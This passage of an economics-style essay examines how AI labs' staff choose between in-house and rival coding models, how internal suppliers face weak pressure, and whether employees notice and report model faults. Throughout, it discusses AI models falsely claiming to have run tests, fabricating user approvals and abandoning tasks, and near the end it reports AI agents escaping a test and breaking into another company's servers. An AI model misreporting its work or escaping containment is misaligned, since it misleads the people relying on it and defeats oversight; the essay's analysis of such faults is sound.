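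Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on a failure to give coding enough priority. One of them, quoted in Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026), traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. A company spokesperson accepted that Google needed to improve at coding and said its teams were working on it. Six current and former employees blamed low morale, according to an Axios report covered in The Next Web's *Google's Gemini delay exposes a deeper problem* (2026), but Google disputed their account. Google has since released Gemini 4, one of the strongest public models, but it is unclear how much the strike team contributed.

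In September, Google let more of its engineers use a rival's model, Claude Opus 5, instead of waiting for its own to catch up. They could use it only through Antigravity and within quotas, as Abdullahi reported in *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default* (2026). A spokesperson confirmed that engineers could use selected outside models for specialized work.

Because engineers run Claude through Antigravity, Google's own platform, Google can count how often they choose it over Gemini and see which kinds of work they use it for. Managers may never find out about an engineer who quietly gives up on Gemini and writes code by hand. The counts could give Google something like a customer churn rate for its own staff. The quotas would distort that rate, though, because an engineer who went back to Gemini after using up the Claude allowance would appear to have returned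 by choice.

### Amazon opens up while Microsoft pulls back

In a November 2025 memo, Amazon told engineers to prefer Kiro, its own coding tool. It also said they played a critical role in shaping such products and that "we use your feedback to aggressively improve them". Amazon was asking staff to give up some exit in return for more voice. This could have improved Kiro, provided that engineers complained about it.

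Many of them complained about the policy instead. By February 2026 engineers needed formal approval to use Claude Code for live products, and about 1,500 employees had supported a call on an internal forum for Amazon to adopt it, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026). They were using voice to get the right to exit, which fits poorly with the idea that captive users will work to improve the tool they have. If users think a much better product already exists, they may see little point in reporting bugs in the worse one.

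The engineers also had a commercial argument. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and sold access to Claude through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models. One employee wrote that customers would ask why they should trust a tool that Amazon had not approved for its own staff. Unlike an ordinary complaint about a coding tool, this one involved a possible loss of sales.

Amazon relented in May 2026, when Jim Haughwout, a vice president, announced that staff could use Claude Code and, from the following week, Codex, both running on Bedrock. Tangermann, in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*, treats the decision as a response to growing demands from employees. Amazon may have had another reason. Its statement mentioned that both tools now ran on its own cloud, where it presumably had fewer worries about its code. Amazon added that 83% of its engineers used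 Kiro, but this is weak evidence of what they preferred, because the company had been restricting the alternatives for the previous six months. A count taken a year after the change would be more informative.

In December 2025, Microsoft gave thousands of employees access to Claude Code, including designers and project managers who had never programmed. Many developers came to prefer it to GitHub Copilot CLI, Microsoft's own command-line coding tool. Microsoft then told the division responsible for Windows, Outlook, Teams and Surface to stop using Claude Code by the end of June 2026. The deadline was the last day of Microsoft's financial year, and Windows Central's *Microsoft cancels Claude Code licenses, shifting developers to GitHub Copilot CLI* suggested that saving money was a likely motive.

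Rajesh Jha, who led the division, said that offering both tools had let Microsoft compare them in real engineering work. Copilot CLI had the advantage of being "a product we can help shape directly with GitHub". So Microsoft let its staff use a rival's tool, learned from the comparison, and then asked them to return to Copilot CLI and say what needed fixing. The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses* pointed out that Copilot CLI still lacked important features and that its developers were now under pressure to add them quickly. Microsoft's order of events may be better than Amazon's, because its engineers had spent six months finding out what to ask for. Neither article had evidence on whether Copilot CLI improved as a result.

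Microsoft's engineers lost a program but could still use the models behind it, because Copilot CLI also ran Claude. The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude* counts both companies among Anthropic's biggest corporate customers. By October 2026, Microsoft had cut its planned spending for the year on internal use of Anthropic's technology by a third, from about $1 billion, but a spokesperson said engineers could still choose other models. An engineer who thinks one model makes false claims about its tests can still switch to another within the program the company chose.

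The latest reported position at each company, as far as rival models are concerned, is as follows.

| Company | Date | What staff could use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | No access to Claude through Anthropic's API |
| xAI | January 2026 | No Claude through Cursor |
| Amazon | May 2026 | Claude Code, then Codex, through Bedrock |
| Google | September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 for more engineers, within quotas |
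| Microsoft | October 2026 | Own coding tool preferred, choice of models inside it |
| Meta | October 2026 | Claude Code for about 30,000 staff, with strict limits in one AI division since June |

### Threatening to resign

Employees who can't switch to a rival's model could still threaten to quit. Yegge said that DeepMind engineers at Google threatened to resign over their access to Claude, which would explain why they had the tool when others didn't. But we have only Yegge's word for this, and the former employee's remark about giving the best people the best tool suggests a more ordinary explanation that involves no threat.

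One claim in Yegge's first post makes the story harder to believe. He wrote that an industry-wide hiring freeze had kept people from changing jobs for more than 18 months, and a threat to resign carries little weight when nobody is hiring. But leading AI researchers faced a very different market. Rival labs were offering them very large sums, and only a fairly small group had the experience to train the best models. A threat to resign over a tool would have been credible from one of these researchers, but probably not from an engineer working on Google's advertising software.

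Many researchers have been able to move to a rival lab. Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 such people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026).

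The figures don't show that the quarter who joined Anthropic did so to use Claude, though an engineer who moves there gets the tool along with the job. Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons for the departures: generous offers from rivals, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, falling morale, and the chance to own stock in Anthropic or OpenAI before it went public. Some longtime employees also missed the open-ended research that had drawn them to DeepMind. At Meta, tens of thousands of staff were using Claude Code by early 2026, but the company hired only three people for each one who left in 2025, so access to Claude Code evidently wasn't enough to keep people.

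A clearer case of job exit at DeepMind began in April 2026, when Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed an open letter against the deal. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, spent months arguing inside the company and resigned in June, citing the deal as the trigger. London staff had begun a union drive in May, partly to regain some bargaining power. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily but offered talks through a conciliation service, and the deal was still in place in August.

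Letting a few hundred researchers use Claude costs Google some money and is a little embarrassing. Giving up a government contract could cost it a great deal more, and would have meant reversing a decision that senior managers had made deliberately. An engineer who gets a coding tool by threatening to resign might therefore achieve nothing by making the same threat over a company policy.

### What a rival's model adds to a complaint

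Hirschman valued an alternative mainly because it lets people threaten to leave. In these cases it also gave employees something to compare their own company's model against. If an employee who has only used Gemini reports that it fails at a long coding task, a colleague can reply that the task is hard. But if the employee has watched Claude finish the same task, they can report that the failure is avoidable, and that complaint is harder to dismiss even if they have no intention of leaving.

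A company could get much of this benefit without letting everyone switch. It could give a varied group of engineers access to rival models, ask them to do the same work with each, and report the differences to the people who train its own model. Google and Microsoft both came close to this. But Google's group was narrow, and an AI researcher may want different things from a coding assistant than someone who maintains Gmail.

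It is hard to judge how much the staff's complaints achieved, because Google was also under pressure from competitors. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google's best models often ranked outside the top five on public leaderboards. Bloomberg had found that Google's leaders were worried about business customers buying coding tools from Anthropic and others. Google would have had good reason to form a strike team even if no engineer had complained. Similarly, Wu's plan to build in-house tools at xAI followed a rival's decision and was not a response to employee pressure.

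Staff comparisons might still have been valuable if they had shown Google what to fix before the market did, but the timing makes this doubtful. According to the engineer in Nolan's August report, Google began neglecting coding in the summer of 2025 and took "a number of months" to realize its mistake. DeepMind's staff received Claude only in the months before April 2026. If they had been able to compare the models a year earlier, the episode would have been a much better test of what access to an alternative can do.

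The complaints were also narrow. Engineers wanted tools that could finish more work, had more features and didn't run out of capacity. The reported reasons for wanting Claude did not include Gemini or Kiro misleading engineers about what it had done. Ability is the easiest thing to compare, since engineers can see which tool completes the task. To compare honesty, an engineer has to check both tools' claims against their work, and few people do that when choosing a coding assistant. Trying a rival's model also helps engineers notice a flaw only where the rival does better. If every available assistant says it has tested code when it hasn't, an engineer who tries them all may conclude that all such tools do this.

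## How do companies treat internal customers who have only one supplier?

An internal customer is a team or employee that uses what another part of the same company supplies, such as an engineer who has to use the company's own AI model. Manufacturers had internal customers long before AI companies did, because one division often makes parts that another assembles. Economists have studied these arrangements since the 1950s, mostly to work out what the buying division should pay and how to keep the supplying division efficient. They had little reason to ask whether the product was honest, because that question doesn't arise with goods like car parts.

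### What should one division charge another?

A transfer price is the amount that one part of a company charges another. The payment makes the company no richer or poorer, but it affects decisions because division managers usually earn bonuses on their own division's profit. If the price is too high, the buying division goes without something the company could have supplied cheaply, and if it is too low, the division uses up something worth more elsewhere.

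*On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (Hirshleifer 1956) gives the standard answer. As Stanford GSB's *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing* summarizes it, the company does best if it charges internal customers the market price or, failing that, the marginal cost, which is the extra cost of making one more unit. *Internal Pricing* (Baldenius 2008) treats these as a single rule, which is to charge marginal cost, including whatever the company gives up by not selling the unit outside. A supplier with spare capacity gives up nothing, but one at full capacity loses an outside sale for every unit its colleagues use.

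Suppose a lab has three equal blocks of computing power. Each costs $2 million to run for a month, and outside customers would pay $5 million for it. Three research teams want one block each, for projects worth $1 million, $3 million and $8 million to the lab. In the last column of the table, there is no outside demand, so a block that no team buys sits idle and costs nothing.

| Price per block | Projects that go ahead | Lab's gain if customers buy the rest | Lab's gain with no outside customers |
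|---|---|---|---|
| Free | All three | $6 million | $6 million |
| Cost ($2 million) | The $3 million and $8 million projects | $10 million | $7 million |
| Market price ($5 million) | The $8 million project | $12 million | $6 million |

The market price works best when customers want the computing, and cost works best when they don't, as Hirshleifer's rule implies.

People also learn different things under each of the three prices. If the computing is free, the teams never find out that they are using something customers would pay for. Their managers learn only that everybody wants more, and have to ration it by quota, queue or argument. If the teams pay cost, the $1 million project drops out, but the team with the $3 million project can't tell that it is displacing a $5 million sale. If the teams pay the market price, that team can tell, and managers can infer that any team still buying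 expects to produce at least $5 million of value.

That inference is weak for research, because a research team has no sales of its own. The lab has to give it a budget, and whoever sets the budget has already guessed what the research is worth. Baldenius adds that headquarters rarely knows the marginal cost of each product, and that supplying divisions tend to inflate the costs they report. Even the outside price can be too high. If the lab would have to cut its prices to sell one more block, that block would bring in less than $5 million, so the teams should get a discount.

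All these prices measure computing, so a lab can't use them to judge whether its model is honest. Suppose staff run a coding model, and one version tests its work while another skips the tests and says it ran them. The dishonest version uses less computing, so it looks cheaper. If the teams catch it and are paying enough to care, they may order less, and the supplier will see demand fall without learning why, as with a cancelled subscription. If nobody catches it, demand may even rise, because work seems to be getting done faster.

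### Competing with customers for chips

Google faces a choice like the one in the example with its tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips it designs, uses and rents out. In August 2026 CNBC reported that limited access to TPUs frustrated many researchers at Google DeepMind while Google Cloud sold the chips to rivals such as Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*. Google had just announced 82% growth in cloud revenue, and the extra money was useful. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) noted that the company was on track to spend $190 billion that year and that its free cash flow had turned negative.

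Researchers had described the problem on the record three months earlier, in Bloomberg's *Google's Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026), which Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished in full. In the summer of 2025, one of them, Andrew Dai, photographed a board game he was playing and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rivals' models could tell him. Dai wanted to fix this, but after discussing it with colleagues he concluded that he would not get enough computing power at Google. He left and founded a startup, Elorian, to work on it.

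Dai had noticed the model's blind spot and could explain it easily, but fixing it required chips. By his account, researchers who wanted more chips concentrated on short-term questions that might improve the next version of Gemini. Even promised chips were not always reliable. Dai said that in 2024 Google paused some research for about a quarter because of a large training run, and that some people abandoned their projects as a result. The blind spot was a failure of ability, but an employee who found a fault in the model's behavior could have the same trouble getting chips to fix it.

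Google once used something close to a transfer price. At Google Brain, which merged with DeepMind in 2023, researchers received credits and bought chips in an internal market where the price moved with demand. Some pooled their credits or used those of teammates who were asleep or on vacation. Researchers could tell from the price how much their colleagues wanted the chips, but not what a cloud customer would have paid for them.

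Researchers could also get more chips by preparing to leave. Anna Goldie said that Google offered her more computing power to dissuade her from founding a startup. She left anyway and found about as much elsewhere as Google had offered. This fits Hirschman's view that managers listen more to people who can leave. But allocating chips this way is a poor method, because the researcher with the best outside offer may not have the most useful project.

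The shortage was probably narrower than the August headlines implied. Google told Bloomberg that it had a rigorous process for allocating computing to its most important priorities. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called securing computing for frontier models the company's "first priority", according to The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips*. Google and the people who complained could both be right, because several of them had wanted to explore ideas outside Google's main plans for Gemini. Many had also left to run startups, which gives them some reason to describe Google as a frustrating place to do research. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reported that Google was still keeping most of its TPUs for itself in July. People also had reasons besides chips to leave DeepMind. Zeki Data's researchers told Fortune that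 tighter rules on publishing research may have made the lab less attractive.

Google isn't necessarily making a mistake by selling scarce chips to a rival either. Anthropic planned to use up to one million of Google's TPUs in an expansion worth tens of billions of dollars. Google also committed $10 billion to Anthropic in April 2026, with another $30 billion possible, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026). It therefore also gains as an investor if Anthropic does well. By Hirshleifer's rule, an internal project worth less to Google than the lost sale should not get the chips.

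It is hard to weigh the customer's signed contract against the value of the research, which is a guess, usually made by somebody who wants the chips. A company that compares the two will tend to favor the contract, and may regret it later. In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) described DeepMind's long-term failure as "Google Cloud's short term gain". Repairing a fault that no customer has complained about would be especially hard to justify in such a comparison.

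### Why in-house suppliers face less pressure

An independent supplier that does poor work can lose the customer, and it usually has to absorb unexpected cost increases. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, argued that these incentives weaken once the supplier and the customer belong to the same company, and that managers can't simply restore them.

Companies forgive internal suppliers more readily than outside ones. A buyer can drop an outside firm the first time it supplies an ordinary part badly, but when a colleague's department does the same, the company investigates, listens to the explanation and considers a second chance. Williamson thought this sensible when the supplier had specialized equipment or skills that would be costly to replace. But people in a company expect equal treatment, so the same leniency spreads to departments that would be easy to replace,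 and some employees take advantage of it by doing the minimum.

Relying on an in-house supplier also affects pay and promotion. The buying division may influence the accounts enough to distort the supplier's reported profit, making it a worse measure of the supplier's performance. People who smooth over disputes are more likely to be promoted than those who argue their side well. Managers trade favors, and few want to abolish their own jobs. A company can therefore keep a weak in-house supplier going for years by approving replacement machines one at a time, without asking whether the whole operation is worth keeping.

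An AI lab's model team is about as specialized as a supplier can be, so some patience with it makes sense. An engineer who reports that the model falsely claimed to have run tests might be told that a fix is planned for the next version, and might accept this from a colleague even though a similar failure would have led them to cancel an outside tool. Williamson also saw advantages in having an in-house supplier, which will change what it makes without renegotiating a contract and whose work the company can examine more thoroughly than an outsider's. The model team can therefore understand the fault better than an outside supplier could, but it risks less by not fixing it.

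### When a manufacturer ended forced purchases

Walker and Poppo (1991), in *Profit Centers, Single-Source Suppliers, and Transaction Costs*, studied an assembly division of a very large US manufacturer. The division had more than $2 billion in revenue and got over half its parts from the company's other divisions. Until a few years before the study, it had virtually no choice but to buy from them. Senior managers dropped this requirement after they saw that competitors were making products of equal quality for less.

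Relations between the divisions became more adversarial, but this doesn't show that the old rule had worked better. In-house parts had been a major source of the assembly division's costs, and its buyers may have argued less then because they had little to gain by it.

Walker and Poppo then asked purchasing managers about 99 supply relationships, 44 of them in-house. The managers rated how hard it was to agree on who would pay when a design or the price of materials changed. The more potential suppliers there were for a part, the easier it was to agree with in-house divisions (for design changes, the correlation with difficulty was −0.55). Among outside suppliers, competition made no difference. Following Williamson, the researchers had expected competition to have less effect on in-house suppliers, because the company would be reluctant to drop them.

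In-house divisions had just lost their guaranteed customer, so they may have taken the threat of losing business more seriously than outside firms did. Most of the outside firms were already the only source of their part and expected to remain so for years. If the same is true of AI labs, a model team could become more responsive once staff have a real alternative, even if few of them switch. But the study covered one company and relied on the buyers' own ratings. It also measured disputes over costs, and a supplier can be easy to deal with about costs while its product is poor.

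Other researchers found that internal trade can be unusually contentious. In 1988, Robert Eccles and Harrison White described divisions that preferred outside suppliers because in-house ones were harder to manage. Managers at Paine Chemical, one of the companies in their study, also said that switching to an outside supplier would be costly. *Influence Activities and Strategic Coordination* found that managers haggled more over price changes inside the company than in comparable outside markets. As in Gehlbach's game, frequent complaining doesn't necessarily indicate much influence.

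### A loss that nobody records

When an unhappy internal customer has to keep using the product, or pays nothing for it, the supplier loses no revenue. The fault still slows the company's work, causes errors and delays research.

Suppose 1,000 engineers each lose two hours a week redoing work that the model had wrongly described as finished. If an hour of their time costs $150, the lab loses $300,000 a week, or $15 million over 50 working weeks. The lab would lose as much in annual revenue if 6,250 customers canceled $200-a-month subscriptions. The finance department would report those cancellations within weeks, but not the lost hours, because the lab pays the same salaries either way and most of the work still gets done, though late. Errors are even harder to count, because a researcher who believes a false test report might abandon a good idea without anyone knowing of the loss.

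The lab might nevertheless care more about those engineers than about the subscribers, because some of the engineers are building its next model. If that model would add $100 million a month to profits, a week's delay would cost about $23 million and might let a rival launch first. A subscriber's cancellation has no comparable effect on research.

But the lost hours may not delay the model. If a project is waiting for chips, engineers who finish sooner will just wait longer. And if the model is late, managers will have several possible explanations. The delay of Google's flagship model, for example, could be attributed to the low priority given to coding, poor morale or the shortage of chips. Managers would struggle to notice if a coding assistant had also caused delay by misreporting its tests. A lab therefore has good reason to care about the lost hours but may never trace them to the assistant's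 behavior unless engineers report the cause or somebody measures it.

### Employees who only appear to use the model

It is especially hard to tell that employees have stopped using a product when they have a reason to hide it, and some at Google had one by early 2026. Managers told some non-technical staff that AI use would count in their performance reviews, and two people in sales described informal weekly quotas, according to People Matters' *Google increases pressure on employees to adopt AI*, which drew on Business Insider. Meta planned to assess employees on their "AI-driven impact" in its 2026 reviews.

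A salesperson with a weekly quota for using the model can ask it to summarize a call, ignore the summary and write another from memory. The usage log then counts the salesperson as a satisfied user, even though they have given up on the model. Economists call this a "get what you pay for" problem: people supply what the employer rewards, which may differ from what the employer wanted. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) discusses such problems, among other subjects. Meta's goal is harder to meet with pointless prompts because it requires results. But an employee who did the work by hand would have a reason to give the model some of the credit, which would hide the exit even better.

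These policies make the usage figures that companies publish less informative. Google had already made AI use a job requirement for some software engineers when it answered Yegge with its count of 40,000 weekly users. Its finance chief had also said that AI agents wrote about half of the company's code, which engineers then reviewed. Neither figure shows how many engineers would have chosen the tools freely, or how much of the code they had to rewrite.

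Research on compulsory software supports this caution. In a 2000 study, Viswanath Venkatesh and Fred Davis followed workers at four organizations as they began using new computer systems. Use was voluntary at two of the organizations and mandatory at the other two. What workers thought others expected of them directly affected their intention to use the system only where use was mandatory. How useful they found the system mattered in both settings, so a company can still learn something from usage under a mandate. But it can't tell from total usage how much is due to the tool's usefulness and how much to pressure from managers.

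Usage targets can do some good. An engineer who tried an early model and gave up may not know that it has improved, and a target gives them a reason to try again and perhaps report what is still wrong. This is Hirschman's case for lock-in, which depends on employees feeling free to complain. An employee whose manager grades AI use may worry that complaining about the model will sound like an excuse for not using it. This probably matters more on some teams than others, since Google lets managers decide whether to evaluate people on their AI use.

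A company could measure concealed exit by suspending the usage target for a random group of employees for a month. If their use fell by half, the target would probably account for about half of the usage in similar teams. The company could also count how often employees keep the model's work and how often they redo it. Either measure would be more useful than a weekly usage total, although the company would still have to ask people why they had stopped using the model.

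## Do employees notice and report faults in their own company's models?

A company that asks employees why they stopped using its model will get a useful answer only if they noticed a fault, thought it worth mentioning and felt safe bringing it up. Suppose the model gives 100 employees a false test report, 30 notice, 15 of those think the fault is worth reporting, and ten report it. The company would also get ten reports if only ten employees encountered a fault and all of them reported it, so managers can't tell from the number of reports how common a fault is.

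### How closely do staff check the model's work?

People who build AI models should be good at noticing what is wrong with them. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analyzed 200,000 transcripts of staff sessions with Claude Code. In August 2025, employees said they used Claude in 59% of their work on average, up from 28% a year earlier. But more than half said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their work. For complex or important tasks, employees described going back and forth with Claude and checking its output.

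Expertise helps people notice a model's faults. Claude once offered a security engineer a solution that the engineer called "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior colleague might propose. A subscriber with less experience could easily have accepted it.

But staff also choose which work to give the model. They tended to hand over tasks that were boring, unimportant or easy to check, and to keep design and strategy for themselves. As a result, they see the model mostly on work where faults are easy to catch. Greenblatt expected misleading behavior to last longest in work that even experts find hard to judge, which is the work these employees were least willing to delegate.

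Employees also check less as they come to trust the model. One engineer compared using Claude Code to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and later even for the daily commute. The transcripts fit this account. Between February and August 2025, the average longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2, while human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Engineers may have compensated by checking more carefully at the end, but they had fewer occasions to notice problems along the way.

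Some employees worried that their skills were fading, and with them the ability to supervise the model. One employee said that 80% to 90% of their questions now went to Claude instead of colleagues. This change may matter for complaints in particular, because people often discover that a problem is widespread by asking colleagues whether they have seen it too, and they may do this less if they talk to each other less.

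Even experts can misjudge how much a model helps them. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterward that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people who can misjudge whether they finished sooner can also overlook an hour spent fixing a model's mistakes.

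Anthropic's study can't show how many faults the company's staff missed, because it wasn't designed to measure that. Its questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, has 24 questions on topics such as usage, time saved and amount of work done. An optional question covers why Claude might have increased the time a task took, and in the interviews people mentioned debugging and cleaning up Claude's code. No question covers whether Claude had misreported its work, or whether the employee had told anyone.

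Anthropic asked for respondents' names in the first question of its survey. It acknowledged that the lack of anonymity may have made answers overly positive, and that employees with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to take part. About half the responses came from posts on internal message channels, and the rest from direct messages to 207 people, of whom 31% replied. An employee who had quietly stopped using Claude could have ignored both. An anonymous survey with a few blunt questions about faults would be a better way for an employer to detect this kind of hidden exit.

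### The tasks that staff rarely see

Employees can only notice faults in the kinds of work they do. In the 2025 study, 55% used Claude daily for debugging and 42% to understand code. The wider public uses Claude for a broader range of tasks. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, found in March 2026 that computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on claude.ai (Anthropic, 2026).

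A later edition sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Anthropic found that code and other technical work made up only about a sixth of conversations in its chat app and Cowork, a product for longer office tasks. Explanations were 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under half on weekends. People asked for recipes around 6 p.m. and for advice about sleep around 5 a.m.

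These figures somewhat overstate the difference. The breakdown by output leaves out Claude Code, where many customers do the same work as Anthropic's engineers, and the staff questionnaire listed mainly coding tasks. Employees presumably also use Claude outside work. Still, an engineer who spends the day debugging is unlikely to notice that the model gives poor advice to someone who can't sleep. Staff may also use a different build from customers, in which case they could miss a fault even when doing the same task.

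This gives some support to the worry that models drift toward what staff need. But the labs' emphasis on coding is weak evidence of drift, because customers pay well for coding tools and the labs want them for their own research. Google is a counterexample, because its engineers badly wanted Gemini to be better at coding and it fell behind anyway. Managers decide how much to invest in a major ability like coding. Drift seems more likely in things nobody plans, such as how much background knowledge an answer assumes.

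The gap between Anthropic's staff and its customers may also be growing. Its early customers were highly technical, much like its staff, while the newest ones use its models for tasks from lower-paid work.

### How loyalty delays a complaint

An employee who notices a fault must still decide whether it matters. Hirschman drew a curve to show how a loyal member behaves as an organization's quality falls. On an invented scale where quality starts at 100, an ordinary member begins to complain at 90 and leaves at 80. A loyal member also begins to complain at 90, but at 80 stays and complains harder. At 65 the loyal member threatens to leave, which gives the complaints more force, and at 60 leaves. The organization therefore gets extra complaints, and a serious threat to leave, as quality falls from 80 to 60.

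Hirschman noticed that this works only if loyal members see the decline. He also described an "unconscious" loyalist, who stays because they don't notice that anything has gone wrong. They look loyal to an outsider but feel no discontent, so they have nothing to say. If they notice the decline only when quality has fallen to 70, the organization hears nothing from them while it falls from 90 to 70, when the problem would have been easier to fix.

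Belief in a lab's mission could make loyal employees either report faults or excuse them. Suppose an employee joined because they thought the company would build honest AI more carefully than its rivals. When the model falsely claims to have run tests, they might see a betrayal of the mission and complain at once. They could also dismiss the false claim as a quirk of an early version, to avoid admitting that the company has made a dishonest model. It would be hard for an outsider to tell an employee who excuses the fault from one who has got used to it and now always asks the model whether it really ran the tests.

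A lab could test whether loyalty makes staff overlook faults by asking them to mark the faults in a set of anonymous transcripts. Half would be told that the model was their own company's, and half that it was a rival's. If the first group marked fewer faults, loyalty would be a likely reason, because habit alone would affect both groups.

Owning stock in the company gives employees a slight reason to report faults internally and a much stronger reason not to complain publicly. For example, an employee who owns 0.001% of a company worth $500 billion has a stake of $5 million. A bug report that leads to a repair worth $100 million to the company would add $1,000 to that stake, while a public complaint that lowers the company's value by 1% would cost the employee $50,000.

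Stock that employees receive only after several years also makes resigning expensive, so a threat to resign is harder to believe. At OpenAI, speaking freely after leaving could also cost employees money. Until 2024, the company required departing employees to sign an agreement not to disparage it to keep equity they had already earned, The Information noted.

Hirschman thought that making a group hard to join could have a similar effect on what its members notice. He drew on a 1959 experiment by the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, in which 63 college women joined a discussion group. Those who first had to read embarrassing sexual material aloud rated a deliberately dull discussion more highly than those who had a mild initiation or none. Hirschman expected people who had gone through a lot to join to be slower to see a decline, because they would rather not find out that joining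 wasn't worth it. But he also expected that once they could no longer deny the decline, they would fight harder than others to reverse it, to justify what they had gone through.

Joining an AI lab can mean months of interviews, a move to San Francisco and arguments with friends who think the industry is reckless. On Hirschman's account, someone who went through this might excuse the model's first few false reports, then become the most persistent critic in the office. This is speculative. Hirschman and the psychologists Philip Zimbardo and Mark Snyder designed an experiment to test the idea, but his book contains only the design.

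### Fear as a reason to report

Lab employees may well be more likely than other workers to report a fault, because many of them joined out of fear of what badly behaved AI could do. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*).

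For someone who believes this, a false claim about a revenue report could be an early sign of a habit that would be disastrous in a more powerful model. The benefit of a repair, B, then includes a small reduction in the risk of a catastrophe, so a complaint can be worth making even when it is unlikely to succeed.

Anthropic's staff reported made-up user approvals and abandoned tasks before its 2026 release, so loyalty evidently hadn't kept all of them from reporting faults. An employee loyal to the mission of safe AI may see criticizing the employer as part of the job, while one loyal mainly to the company and its leaders may see it as disloyal.

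But fear probably makes people more alert to some faults than others. A researcher looking for signs of deception may have little interest in a model that writes bloated prose or gives a nervous beginner an answer too hard to follow. And someone who thinks it vital that their own lab stay ahead of less careful ones has a reason to keep quiet about anything that could delay a release. Overall, belief in the mission seems likely to encourage reports of faults that look dangerous more than reports of ordinary faults that annoy customers.

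### Why employees keep quiet

Researchers have found that employees often stay silent about problems they consider important. In a theoretical paper in 2000, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that silence can become normal throughout an organization when managers dislike bad news and assume that they know best. In 2003 Morrison, Milliken and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from various industries, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason, which 30% gave, was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or in some other negative way. A quarter thought that speaking up would do no good.

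James Detert and Amy Edmondson studied a setting closer to an AI lab, a large high-technology company with formal procedures for raising serious problems. About half of the roughly 190 people they interviewed felt it was unsafe to speak up. People also held back ideas for improvements that managers would probably have welcomed. In a 2011 article based on these interviews and three further studies, Detert and Edmondson traced much of this silence to unspoken rules that people bring from earlier jobs and from the rest of life. One is that a boss will take criticism of a procedure as criticism of whoever created it. Another is that nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.

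Both rules could suppress complaints about a model's behavior. An engineer who complains about the model's flattering tone is criticizing the work of the colleagues who trained it, and may have only an impression as evidence. A crash is easier to report because it comes with an error message. Some of OpenAI's internal testers felt only that a 2025 update to GPT-4o was slightly off.

Employees' fears about speaking up are sometimes justified. In a field study and two experiments published in 2012, Ethan Burris found that managers gave lower performance ratings to employees who spoke up to challenge existing practices than to those who spoke in support of them. Managers were also less willing to endorse the challengers' ideas, and tended to see the challengers as less loyal and more threatening.

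None of this research took place at an AI lab, and a sample of 40 interviews is small. The studies also mostly concern what people say to their bosses, whereas an engineer can post a strange transcript in a channel for colleagues who are interested in them. Where this is routine, reporting a fault may take no courage, though it takes more when the manager has already accepted the fault as a trade-off.

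### Dissent in 2026

The best-known recent cases concern dissent, which is far riskier for an employee than reporting a bug. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the researchers had done.

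The researchers disagree. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in July, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

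Outsiders don't have enough information to decide who is right. But the researchers' letter also expressed fear that the dismissals, and what OpenAI said about them, had discouraged open disagreement about safety. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations could get them dismissed, and many will avoid anything that looks similar. OpenAI could reduce this effect by explaining more precisely what is and isn't allowed, although it may not be able to without revealing the information it wants to protect.

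A lawsuit against xAI is more directly about model behavior. A former engineer alleges that the company fired him after he repeatedly warned about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. If the allegation is true, employees can risk their jobs even by complaining about how a model behaves. However, the lawsuit gives only one side, and the engineer may have been challenging the company's priorities as well as reporting faults.

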